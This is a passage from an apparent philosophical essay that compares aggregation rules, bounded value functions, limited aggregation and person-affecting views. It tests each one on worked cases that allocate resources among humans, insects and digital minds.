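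Like following the likeliest moral theory, the simple version gives results that depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we split the 20% chance of insect sentience into a million equally likely versions that differ in exactly how much each insect feels, every version falls below the threshold and insects get no weight.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. It ranks an option's possible results from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem of description but leaves a sharp cutoff at the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it, which is the second defect in Wilkinson's dilemma. Tail discounting is also still reckless above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a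 0.000011 probability of a large enough payoff is still better than any sure good.

### Losses

The exponential cap has an advantage over most other curves. If the rest of the world contains a known amount of welfare, b, adding b to every possible result multiplies each result's distance from the maximum by the same factor, e^(−b/10,000). The ranking of options therefore stays the same. Russell uses a function of this kind to show that one can reject fanaticism about good outcomes without letting known facts about ancient Egypt affect present choices. (The unaffected insects caused trouble because their welfare was uncertain, and depended on the same question as the benefits.)

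The drawback is that losses have no cap. As W falls below zero, the curve drops ever more steeply. A loss of 100,000 units scores about −220 million, although no gain can score more than 10,000. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 210,000 units then outweighs an otherwise certain gain of any size, while a plain sum would count that risk as an expected loss of 0.0002 units. The cap was meant to prevent Pascal's bugging, but it creates a far worse form of it, in which a remote risk of harming microbes can outweigh any benefit.

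Capping losses as well, for example by using the mirror image of the curve below zero, would remedy this but encourage gambling with disasters. A certain loss of 10,000 units scores −6,321, while a 50% chance of losing a trillion scores −5,000, so the gamble ranks higher. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about bad outcomes is even less plausible than timidity about good ones, partly because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

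Capping both ends also makes the choice depend on other beings again, even when their welfare is known. A curve with a floor and a ceiling has to bend upwards near the floor and downwards near the ceiling, so adding a fixed amount to every result can move a choice from one bend to the other. If the rest of the world's welfare were −2,000,000, the mirrored curve would rank the insect option first even if insects had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being sentient.

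Russell proves a general version of this result. Suppose that some standard assumptions about risk hold, and that enough good or bad in one place can offset a change elsewhere. Then any theory on which known lives don't matter to a choice that leaves them unaffected must be fanatical about gains or about losses. A designer could drop the assumption about offsetting by capping the value of each region of the universe separately. But then moving people between regions could change the value of the world without changing anyone's welfare, much as redrawing groups does under Hong's rule.

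Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that caps and tail discounting don't remove fanaticism from most real decisions. In the standard examples, a disaster is certain unless a long shot succeeds. In reality, good and bad futures usually both have substantial probabilities, and our choices shift those probabilities slightly, as one vote does in an election.

The mirrored curve can do worse than a plain sum here. Suppose the world's total welfare will be either 1,000,000 or −1,000,000, with equal probability. We can either add 1,000 units for certain or shift a probability of one billionth from the bad future to the good one. The shift raises expected total welfare by only 0.002 units. But the mirrored curve ranks the shift first, because both futures lie on flat parts of the curve, where another 1,000 units add almost nothing.

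Tarsney shows that completely avoiding this kind of fanaticism requires giving up one of three very plausible principles: that preferences never run in a circle, that improving an option's results improves the option in a minimal sense, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow some options to be incomparable, so that reason neither requires nor forbids taking the long shot. A decision-maker could then rationally decline to spend everything on microbes, but an automated objective would still need another rule for choosing.

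## Refusing to add up small claims against large ones

Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, leaves some benefits out altogether, whereas caps and diminishing returns count every benefit but shrink the weight of a very large total. Under limited aggregation, we may add up many individuals' claims to our help only if each claim is large enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim.

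In the usual example, we can either save a young adult from dying or spare a large number of people a mild headache. Many of us would save the life however many headaches there were, but would also say that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life. Utilitarians add up the smaller harms in both cases, and someone who always helps whoever is worst off adds them up in neither. Limited aggregation matches both common judgments by adding up the smaller harms only in the paraplegia case.

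As Lohmar recounts, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that headaches are irrelevant when a life is at stake, but lasting paralysis is relevant. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives the standard reason for ignoring the headaches, which is that no one suffers anything worse than a headache, however many people have one.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A claim is stronger the more its holder stands to gain and the worse off they would be without help. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under the rule, we should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

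Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are strong enough by asking how far people may favour themselves. Someone whose medicine could save a stranger's life may keep it to prevent their own paraplegia, but it would be wrong to keep it to avoid a headache. This makes paraplegia, but not a headache, relevant to a death.

In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64% of 532 respondents gave this pair of answers, and only 4% would add up the smaller harms in both cases. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, but Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, also found such intuitions to be widespread in three experiments with 383 participants. Voorhoeve also notes that the public was outraged in 1990 when Oregon officials ranked tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening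 appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective.

### The test cases

The rule doesn't set how strong a claim must be to count as relevant. The calculations below assume that it must be at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, and measure strength only by the size of the benefit.

In the many-insects case, each human has a claim to 1 unit of welfare and each insect has a claim to a millionth of a unit. The insects' claims are too small to count against the humans', so the human option scores 1,000, the mixed option 900 and the insect option 0. The human option would still rank first if it helped one human and the insect option helped 10^30 insects. Doubt about whether insects matter doesn't change the ranking, because their claims already don't count. The number of beings the choice doesn't affect makes no difference either, since they have no claims in it.

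But now humans dominate, and the compromise loses again. Even if each human gained only a hundredth of a unit, a small convenience, a single human would outweigh any number of insects gaining a millionth each. Giving extra weight to the worse off might help the insects, whose welfare is presumably close to zero, but it would have to multiply their claims by 100,000 to make them relevant in the original case. Lohmar points out that weights that large would contradict the headache judgment, because mild headaches could then outweigh a life if the people who had them were badly enough off.

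If the digital minds in the cheap-minds case already exist and need resources to have any welfare, each has a claim to 100 units, while each human has a claim to 1. The human claims are therefore irrelevant, and the digital minds get everything. With a lower threshold the human claims would count, but the resources would still go to the digital minds, since they get 1,000 times as much welfare from them. Whether minds that don't yet exist have claims is a separate question.

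Limited aggregation prevents beings with small claims from dominating through numbers, but it makes domination by beings with very large claims worse. It can even favour a digital mind that uses resources badly. Suppose that sustaining one digital mind took the same resources as sustaining 1,000 humans. A plain sum of welfare would favour the humans by 1,000 to 100, but under limited aggregation their claims would all be too small to count against the digital mind's. Small digital minds at welfare 0.01 would get nothing, however many of them we could sustain with the resources one human needs.

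Refusing to add up small claims also rewards anyone who can merge them into a large one. If a computer system could count either as 100 minds with 1 unit at stake each or as a single mind with 100 units at stake, its owner has an incentive to argue that it is a single mind, because human claims would then be too small to count against its claim.

### Lohmar's argument from high-welfare species

Lohmar asks whether any number of benefits to a "low-welfare species", whose members have a welfare range several orders of magnitude smaller than ours, could outweigh saving one human life. There is a simple argument that they could not. Because the range is so small, even the largest benefit to such an animal is tiny compared with saving a human life. If no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a comparatively huge one, then no number of benefits to these animals can outweigh saving that life.

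Lohmar tests this argument on an imaginary species that is to us as we are to insects. With the same resources, we could either give one member of this species a benefit a million times as large as the largest possible human benefit, or give a billion humans that largest human benefit. Helping the humans would produce 1,000 times as much welfare. But each human benefit is tiny compared with the single being's, so the simple argument implies that we should help the single being. Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong, and that seems right. This judgment only denies that the being has absolute priority over humans. It still allows that one such being might matter more than a million humans.

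Lohmar also thinks we have little reason to suspect ourselves of bias here, because we know of no such species and few people take seriously the idea that sentient AI could become one. Someone designing an objective for a world with digital minds has more reason to suspect bias, since human resources may depend on the answer. But insects could accept the judgment for the same reason humans do, and it would protect them from us.

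A defender of human priority could say that benefits that are large in absolute terms are always relevant, and that human lives qualify but insect lives do not. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly distrust a moral threshold placed just below humans. Members of the high-welfare species would presumably set the threshold above anything that can happen to a human.

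Lohmar then gives two arguments for counting benefits to low-welfare species. One is that ignoring them is unfair. Charities can nearly always save more human lives with more money, so anyone who gave any human life priority over any number of insects would never help insects, however cheaply they could do so. Even the minute it takes to let a trapped bee out of a room would be wasted, since enough saved minutes could help a human. Lohmar compares this to choosing between healthy and disabled people. People disagree about whether it is unfair to save a healthy person rather than a disabled person whose life would contain less welfare, but it would obviously be unfair to save one healthy person no matter how many disabled people could be saved instead.

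The other argument appeals to empathy. An insect's greatest joy may be slight by our standards, but it is the best thing that can happen to the insect, and its life is all it has. Even if no insect can think about its life this way, we can ask what would matter from its position. Lohmar thinks it would be arrogant to treat an animal's greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

Neither argument is conclusive, as Lohmar says. Someone who accepts limited aggregation could reply that we owe individuals fairness in proportion to what each has at stake, and that a small good doesn't become larger just because its owner can have nothing better. But anyone who makes this reply must also give up the human claims in the cheap-minds case, because a human life is all that a human has.

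### A rule that counts large shares of a small life

To make room for these arguments, we could compare benefits as shares of each being's own welfare range. Used alone, this approach errs in the other direction. Suppose that curing a human headache and saving a bee's life produce equal welfare. The headache is a tiny share of the human's range, while the bee's life is nearly all of the bee's, so the approach implies that we should save one bee rather than cure any number of headaches. Lohmar rejects this, holding that we should surely spare every human a headache rather than save a single bee.

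He therefore tentatively proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough compared with the competing benefit, either in absolute size or as a share of the being's own welfare range. Headaches fail both tests against a human life. They pass the absolute test against a bee's life, so enough headaches can outweigh it. Bee lives pass the relative test against human lives, as do human lives against the lives of a high-welfare species.

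This gives up the absolute protection of humans. Suppose again that one unit is a tenth of a human's welfare range. If an insect's range is a millionth of a human's, a millionth of a unit is also a tenth of the insect's range, so the insects' claims become relevant. If we add up relevant benefits at their absolute size, as Voorhoeve does, the insect option beats the human option by 1,000 to 1, as it does on the plain sum.

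Suppose the insects are black soldier flies, whose welfare range is 0.013 of a human's by Rethink Priorities' median estimate. The same millionth of a unit is then 1 part in 130,000 of each fly's range, and the human option wins. The insects do worse in this version only because the benefit stays fixed while their capacity grows. A real programme would more likely change a fly's life by some fraction of its range. With the threshold at a tenth, the flies' claims become relevant once each fly gains 1% of its range, or 0.0013 units. Helping a trillion flies that much produces 1.3 billion units of welfare, and about 770,000 flies would outweigh the 1,000 humans. If each fly gained 0.9% of its range, the claims would fall below the threshold and would not be counted, even with a trillion flies.

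So Lohmar's rule decides whether insects count, but doesn't limit how much they count once they do. It works similarly in the cheap-minds case. Human lives are now relevant, so the rule saves the humans when one digital mind costs as much as 1,000 humans. At the case's original costs, the digital minds still produce more welfare and get everything.

### From lives to headaches in small steps

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that anyone who adds up harms of similar severity must accept that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. Most people would agree that one death is better than a million broken legs, and that a million broken legs are better than ten billion mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than ten billion mild headaches. Where a step seems too large, we can insert other harms, such as a sprained ankle, until each harm is only slightly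 worse than the next.

Breaking the chain without giving up transitivity requires a harm so bad that no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh it. Death is the obvious candidate, but Norcross asks whether anyone really believes that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that the general argument relies on a false assumption. The argument does depend on the series of harms reaching death in a finite number of steps, which ever-smaller steps might never do. But this gap matters little when we can write out a short series in full.

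Refusing to add up small claims against large ones can produce a circular ranking when animals have different welfare ranges. Suppose we can give 1 unit of welfare to one human, or 0.1 unit to each of 20 larger animals, or 0.01 unit to each of 400 smaller ones, and so on, with each group 20 times as numerous as the last and each benefit a tenth as large. After six steps, 64 million insects get a millionth of a unit each. The total benefit doubles at every step, from 1 unit to 64. If claims in neighbouring groups are always relevant to each other, the larger of the two groups always takes priority. But the human takes priority over the insects, because each insect's claim is too small to count against the human's.

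Voorhoeve's rule avoids a deadlock when all seven options are available at once. The human then has the strongest claim, only the 20 larger animals have relevant claims against it, and they win by 2 units to 1. The drawback is that the choice depends on options that are not chosen. If helping the human becomes impossible, the 20 animals' claims become the strongest, and the 400 smaller animals beat them by 4 units to 2. Someone could therefore keep resources away from the 400 by adding an option to help one human, knowing that this option would lose.

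Voorhoeve answers that ordinary morality works like this too. Suppose you have a spare room and may refuse to take in an asylum seeker. Then a friend asks to stay, and you owe him the favour because of an old promise. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may give it to the asylum seeker, since that does much more good. The friend's request makes it wrong to leave the room empty even though you don't grant it. In the same way, the presence of a person facing death can make it wrong to attend to minor harms, even if we are not required to save that person.

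This is a good answer for an individual with duties to particular people. It helps less when an objective must rank thousands of options, because whoever chooses which options to include can influence the result.

### Choices that go wrong together

Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation also fails when we combine choices. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart uses hospital wards to explain the problem. Assume that four lost limbs are as bad as one death, that four lost fingers are as bad as one case of paraplegia, and that lost fingers are irrelevant to a death. We should then help a ward with five people about to lose a limb rather than a ward with one dying patient. We should also help 1,000 people about to lose a finger rather than 100 people facing paraplegia.

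Now suppose the hospital merges the two losing wards into one and the two winning wards into another. If we still help the winners, the result is absurd. We should save the dying patient over the 1,000 fingers. But if we add 100 people facing paraplegia to the patient's side, and only five facing the loss of a limb to the other, we would have to switch sides. To avoid this, we have to say that the two losing wards win once they merge.

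Hart accepts this, but argues that combinations often behave differently from their parts. A football team whose players are each better than their counterparts can lose to a team that plays well together. He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In the merged wards, this sets the five limbs against the cases of paraplegia, which more than balance them. Nothing is left to outweigh the death, so the fingers remain irrelevant. We can also give each patient who loses out a better explanation, by pointing to someone with a similar need.

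Hart would treat choices separately when they do not constrain each other, but this can also cause problems. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu describes a rescuer who knows in advance about three choices among people on six islands. The example assumes that saving 20 arms outweighs saving a life, that saving 20 fingers outweighs saving an arm, and that no number of fingers outweighs a life.

| Day | Options | Choice under limited aggregation |
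|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

The rescuer saves 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The opposite choices would have saved 2 lives, 80 arms and 3,200 fingers, twice as many of each.

Wu, who defends limited aggregation, says its supporters must choose between two ways of deciding over time. They can judge each day's choice by the people it affects, and accept the smaller rescue. Or they can choose the best overall plan, and save the two lives on Monday even though they would save the 40 arms if that were the only choice. Horton objects that Monday's decision would then depend on whether the rescuer's weak heart will last until Tuesday. Wu replies that this conflict isn't unique to limited aggregation. For example, we may think each extra second of pain is worth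 accepting to spare a hundred strangers an hour of it, and still deny that anyone must accept decades of pain to provide many such benefits.

Planning is the better choice for an institution because, without it, the institution would knowingly rescue half as many people from every kind of harm. But planning requires the institution to predict its later choices, and a foundation that funds work on humans, chickens and insects from one budget may choose differently from one with a separate budget for each.

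### Small risks of large harms

Most real choices involve risk, and it isn't obvious whether a small risk of death is a small claim or a large one. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that we can't both refuse to sacrifice a life to cure headaches and accept tiny risks of death to cure them, because someone will probably die if we keep taking those risks. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a numerical version of a similar argument. One death is better than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death each, since we should expect that to kill five of them. But each of the five million would be better off with the risk than with a day-long headache. By transitivity, one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

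Speed limits involve the same trade-off. Norcross observes that a national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives and mostly cause inconvenience, yet few people think the country must impose one. Even if drivers choose the risk and benefit from faster roads, that doesn't justify the deaths of children who have no say, or of people who never go near a car and die from the extra pollution.

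One way to fit risk into limited aggregation is to discount each person's claim by the probability of the harm. This "ex ante" approach permits people to take small risks for their own benefit, but Francis shows that it neglects victims we can't identify. Suppose we can either save one Californian, Ted, from certain death or save 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand, which is too small to be relevant to Ted's certain death, so the ex ante approach requires us to save Ted and let 800 people die.

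The "ex post" approach treats a death that is almost certain to happen to someone as we would treat the death of a known person. It supports saving the 800, but seems to forbid vaccinating 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease if the vaccine carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, even though the vaccine is worth the risk for every child. Francis's main objection is that it makes one person's claim depend on how many others share the risk. To prevent millions of broken fingers, we may ignore a one-in-100-million chance of death if only Bill faces it, but not if 99 million people each face that chance in a lottery that will almost certainly kill one of them. Bill's risk is the same as that of each person in the lottery, and limited aggregation was supposed to compare individuals one at a time.

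Francis concludes that a small risk of death must be relevant when weighed against a certain death. In another of his cases, we should prevent a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die rather than save 100 Texans from certain death, because this saves 800 people in expectation instead of 100.

This matters for insects and microbes because their sentience is uncertain. Suppose a designer adopts Lohmar's rule, tests each benefit for relevance as if the being were sentient, and only then multiplies by the probability that it is. Saving a microbe's life would be relevant to saving a human's, and enough microbes would outweigh the human even at one-in-a-billion odds of sentience, which is Pascal's bugging again. If she discounts for probability before testing for relevance, the microbes no longer count, but the eight million New Yorkers don't either. To exclude the microbes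 and keep the New Yorkers, she would have to treat uncertainty about whether a being is sentient differently from uncertainty about whether it will be harmed.

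## Counting only those who will exist anyway

A digital mind that nobody has built yet may have no claim on anyone. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." People who hold person-affecting views, which build on this slogan, judge a choice by how it affects particular individuals, so they don't count the happiness an extra being would have as a reason to create it. Pummer (2024) explains in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that someone we never create has no point of view from which to complain.

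On a strong version of this view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Weak versions treat this as one consideration among several. Shulman and Bostrom mention giving extra weight to those who already exist, but that weight would have to exceed digital minds' advantage in welfare per unit of resources. If creating digital minds yields 1,000 times as much welfare per unit as spending on existing humans, and the humans' welfare counts 100 times as much, the digital minds still get all the resources. This illustrates Hong's point that only strong versions reliably block the replacement of humans.

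Bader defends a strong version of this view in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*. He objects that, on the total view, people are containers for happiness, and their happiness matters because it improves the world, not because it is good for them. He also denies that existing can be better for someone than never existing, because the comparison needs two lives and there is only one. He concludes that populations of different sizes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. But he ranks populations of the same size by total welfare, even if they have no members in common.

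This protects future humans less than one might expect. A future with 100 humans at welfare 1 is incomparable with one that has 1,000 digital minds at welfare 100, but it is worse than one with exactly 100 such minds.

### When the choice decides who will exist

Policies with long-run effects usually change who is born. In Pummer's example, cutting carbon emissions would leave each of the eight billion people alive now slightly worse off, but trillions of people living two centuries from now or later would have much better lives. The policy would also change when people conceive children, so those trillions would be different people from those who would live without it. If we carried on as before and future lives were still worth living, nobody could complain. Yet it seems clear that we should adopt the policy. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

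In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses a simpler case to divide these views into two kinds. Suppose we must create either Amy at welfare 1 or Bobby at welfare 100. Narrow views permit creating Amy, because her life would be good and Bobby would never exist to be harmed. Wide views require us to create Bobby, so they also support the carbon policy, at least when the number of future people is the same either way.

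Most person-affecting views also hold that we have no duty to create happy beings but do have a duty not to create miserable ones, who would have a complaint. This asymmetry doesn't follow from the slogan alone. If existing can't be better for someone than never existing, it presumably can't be worse either, and *The Person Affecting Restriction* notes that it is far from clear how person-affecting principles entail the asymmetry.

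Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, turns these ideas into a rule that a designer could calculate with. To compare two options, add up three things:

- the difference in total welfare for everyone who exists under both options;
- the difference for those who exist under only one option, counting an equal number on each side;
- the welfare of any surplus people in the larger population, but only if it is negative.

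The second term makes this a wide view. It is also what Thomas calls a hard view, meaning that we should not impose burdens on existing people just to add happy ones. On a soft view, the happiness of new people can justify some of these burdens without making them obligatory.

The table applies Thomas's rule to the cheap-minds case, assuming that existing beings get no further welfare without the resources and that surplus people have their group's average welfare.

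| Who exists before the choice | Giving humans all 100 units | Giving digital minds all 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 0 |
| Humans and digital minds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Neither (the choice creates 100 humans or 1,000 minds at 100) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Neither (the choice creates 100 humans or 10 million minds at 0.01) | 100 | 1 |

Under a wide view, humans take priority if they are the only ones who already exist. If the choice is about who will make up the next generation, the view compares 100 humans with 100 of the minds and ignores the surplus. Small minds then lose, because their only advantage is their number, but we would be obliged to create better-off minds instead of humans. A narrow view would let us create either, so it protects our descendants only if we want to have them.

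### Creating first and counting afterwards

The first two rows of the table show that person-affecting principles protect humans' share only until digital minds exist. Before then, the minds' potential welfare gives us no reason to create them, so humans keep everything. Once the minds exist, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the complications that person-affecting principles introduce disappear, and the minds' welfare counts in full.

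Suppose a decision-maker has 100 units to distribute each year, and each existing digital mind can use a tenth of a unit. A company builds ten minds at its own expense and then doubles their number every year. Each unit does more good for the minds than for humans, so the minds get as much as they can use, which is 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second and 64 in the seventh. In the eighth year they could use 128 units, so humans get nothing, even though the rule never gave anyone a reason to create a digital mind.

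Humans might lose even sooner if the minds use extra hardware to run faster. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this matters especially for person-affecting views, since the benefit goes to a mind that already exists. If the ten original minds could use all 100 units this way, humans would get nothing from the first year.

A decision-maker who foresees this could count the later losses against creating the minds. On a hard view, it would then be wrong to create them. On a narrow view, however, only losses to people who will exist either way count. If the humans who lose out are born later, and the arrival of digital minds affects which humans are born, none of them would be worse off than if the minds had not been created.

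Foresight also doesn't help if somebody else creates the minds and the objective covers only how resources are shared. The designer would need some control over their creation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could have babies every few minutes, society might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, and that similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds.

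Copying makes it even harder to say who already exists. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. Suppose a mind at welfare 100 makes 999 copies of itself. If the copies are new people, their happiness gives us no reason to make them on this view, but if they are continuations of the original, copying gives an existing being another 99,900 units of welfare. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) uses cases in which one person splits in two to argue that these views either face the same problems as impersonal ones or are not very person-affecting.

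### Animals with short lives

None of this affects the many-insects case or the doubtful-insects case, because all the humans and insects exist whichever option we choose.

Over a longer period, a strict version that counts only those who will exist anyway leaves out nearly all the insects. Suppose each year for a century we can give either 1 unit to each of 1,000 humans or a millionth of a unit to each of a trillion insects. The insects live for a year, the humans alive now live for another 50, and the choice affects the identity of everyone born later.

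| Programme | Everyone counts | Only those who will exist anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Helping humans | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Helping insects | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The insects' lead falls from 1,000:1 to 20:1. If the insect programme took a year to set up, its score would fall to zero, because every insect it helped would hatch after the decision. But a strict view also ignores half the benefits to humans, and would ignore all of them if they started in 50 years' time. As Shulman and Bostrom note, on such a view we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations, and may have a reason not to if the effort makes people alive today worse off.

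A wide view brings the later humans back into the count, along with the insects. If the number of insects is the same either way, Thomas's second term counts all of them, and the lead returns to 1,000 to 1. A designer who wants to count future people but not future insects would need a reason other than the fact that the choice determines which individuals will exist.

### Why bad lives can still dominate

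Because of the asymmetry, large numbers of beings can still dominate, but only if their lives are bad. Suppose a farming project would give 1,000 existing humans 1 unit each and, as a side effect, add a trillion insects. If each insect's life is worth a millionth of a unit, the insects don't count under Thomas's rule and the project scores 1,000. If each life is worth minus a millionth, the project scores −999,000. As with Hong's rule, the result depends on whether insects' lives are good or bad.

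The same applies to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom observe that on asymmetric views we should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating minds with enormous negative welfare. This is easier to accept than letting happy minds dominate, since many people already think that preventing terrible suffering should take priority over luxuries. But the suffering of easily created minds still has the same unlimited influence as it does when everyone's welfare is simply added up.

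Every large population will contain some bad lives, so the designer must also decide whether good lives can make up for them. In one of Thomas's examples, Adam exists alone with a good life, and we could add Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a slightly bad one. Abel could complain about being created, but nobody could complain if Adam remained the only person. If only complaints count, we shouldn't add the three, and by the same reasoning we should welcome human extinction, because any long future will include people like Abel. Thomas finds this unconvincing. The good lives may justify creating all three people, though they can't oblige us to do so.

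Thomas's rule allows this by adding up the welfare of all the surplus people before checking whether the total is negative, which creates a loophole. If the developers of the farming project also created 10,000 digital minds at welfare 100, their million units of happiness would cancel the insects' million units of misery and make the project permissible. Shulman and Bostrom mention other asymmetric views on which we have a duty to keep the total welfare of the future above zero. On those views, creating happy minds could become extremely important if the rest of the future looked bad.

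Thomas extends the rule to uncertain choices using three principles. We can apply them to a mind whose welfare would be either 100 or −40, depending on a coin toss.

1. Making the choice larger should not change the verdict, so we can imagine creating two such minds, both of which do well on heads and badly on tails.
2. Each mind's own chances matter, not which side of the coin is lucky for it. We can therefore reverse the coin for one of them, so that exactly one does well however it lands.
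3. It doesn't matter which of the two does well, so we can let it be the same one each time.

We now have a risk-free choice between creating nobody and creating two minds, one at 100 and one at −40. Thomas proves that these principles extend any theory of risk-free choices to risky ones. Extending the rule above in this way means using expected numbers and expected welfare throughout, so creating the mind would be permissible if it made nobody else worse off. A designer who thinks good lives can't make up for Abel's would have to forbid creating it.

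Thomas concludes that a great many views that include the asymmetry support work to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives, even if this leaves people alive now somewhat worse off.

### Neutrality that cancels harm

Broome (2005) argues in *Should We Value Population?* that Narveson's slogan can't be right as a claim about which outcomes are better. The slogan implies a neutral range of welfare levels, at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse. Rabinowicz (2009) illustrates the argument in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* with three possible worlds, where welfare levels 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range.

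| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding Cain at level 1 can't be exactly as good as not adding him. If it were, adding him at level 3 would be too, and the two additions would be equally good even though level 3 is better for Cain and no worse for anyone else. So A and B must be incomparable. C is better than B, since Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. Since B is not worse than A, C can't be worse than A either. Yet C differs from A only in that Eve is worse off, which is bad, and Cain exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out the harm to Eve.

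When more people are added, greedy neutrality can neutralize far larger harms. Rabinowicz describes a version in which Adam falls from 30 to 3 and Eve from 40 to 3, while 100 new people appear at level 3. The result is again not worse, although Rabinowicz thinks the argument is weaker here because each new person gains so little. In the case of cheap digital minds, impoverishing humans would not make the world worse as long as enough such minds were created at the same time. On Bader's view, a single extra person is enough to make any two populations incomparable, however much everyone else loses.

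Broome's own example is climate change. *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate that climate change will kill about seven million people a year by 2100 in a pessimistic scenario, or about 1.5 million if the world makes moderately strenuous efforts to limit it. But climate change will also alter the size of every later generation. If these changes are greedily neutral, they could cancel the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad overall. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range.

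Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" was only supposed to mean neither better nor worse, which doesn't imply that we can ignore added people when judging an outcome as a whole. Broome's own alternative, a critical-level view that leaves the exact level vague, also fails to imply that the large losses to Adam and Eve make the world worse. In the example with 100 new people, the original world scores 68 and the new one 204 if the level is 1, but 64 and 0 if the level is 3. Qizilbash's *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality* also defends a neutral range, on which the worlds with and without the added person are "on a par".

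Rabinowicz shows that a neutral range is coherent. But much of its appeal to a designer was that it seemed to let us leave potential digital minds out of the calculation, and on Rabinowicz's reading we can't.

### Duties instead of better outcomes

Broome suggests that the slogan may be partly right as a claim about duty. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong if they choose not to. Pummer develops a view of this kind by distinguishing reasons that can make an act obligatory from reasons that can only make it permissible. For example, if you would lose your legs by saving a stranger, that makes it permissible not to save them, but it doesn't make saving them wrong. On Pummer's view, the suffering in a possible life can make it obligatory not to create that life, while the happiness in it can only make creating it permissible.

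This keeps the asymmetry without forbidding every birth that would involve some suffering. It also offers an answer to the non-identity problem, because we can have a duty to bring about lives with less suffering instead of different lives with more. But since happiness can't create duties, these reasons alone don't settle a choice between two lives without suffering that differ only in happiness. And if engineers could build very happy minds that never suffered, the same reasoning would seem to favour creating them instead of human children.

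Jasper Lohmar (not the Lohmar who wrote about low-welfare species) criticizes a different explanation of the asymmetry, which holds that a bad life is worse for someone than never existing, but a good life is not better. In *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically* (2026), Lohmar argues that such accounts lead to intransitive rankings and could justify discounting the interests of future generations. Pummer's account largely avoids this criticism because it doesn't rank outcomes.

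Thornley's objections do apply to duties. For narrow views, the difficulty comes from adding a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby:

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never exists |
| 2 | never exists | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

If we may still choose option 1, we may pass up option 3, which is better for Amy, adds only a good life and leaves everyone equal. If we may choose option 3, we may cut Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to create Amy with a mediocre life, which even total utilitarianism forbids. And if only option 2 is permissible, adding option 3, which we may not choose, has made option 1 wrong when it was permissible before.

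Wide views have trouble with choices made one after another. Suppose that pulling one lever creates Amy at welfare 1 and pulling another prevents Bobby's creation at welfare 100. On a person-affecting view, each pull is permissible when considered separately. But if someone ties the levers together, so that we must pull both or neither, we have to choose between creating Amy and creating Bobby, and on a wide view it is wrong to pull them. It seems strange that tying the levers together could make pulling both wrong.

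Defenders can respond by letting past choices matter, so that someone who has created Amy must not then prevent Bobby's creation. They can appeal to resolute choice, the idea that we should adopt a permissible long-term plan and stick to it. Thornley objects that Amy's life is already settled by then, so the new duty can't be for her sake. If it is for Bobby's sake, it should apply whether or not Amy exists. The view would also imply that a parent who had an unhappy child decades ago has a duty to have a happier one now.

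A long-term plan is less strange for an institution than for a parent, because an institution can treat several projects as parts of one programme. But under such a plan, a developer that had already created a mind at welfare 1 could have a duty to create one at welfare 100 when the chance arose, although the slogan was supposed to rule out duties to create happy minds. If the institution instead judges each project separately, a developer could get approval for the worse mind first and cancel the better one later. The institution would have rejected that result as a single proposal.

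## Side constraints and reserved shares

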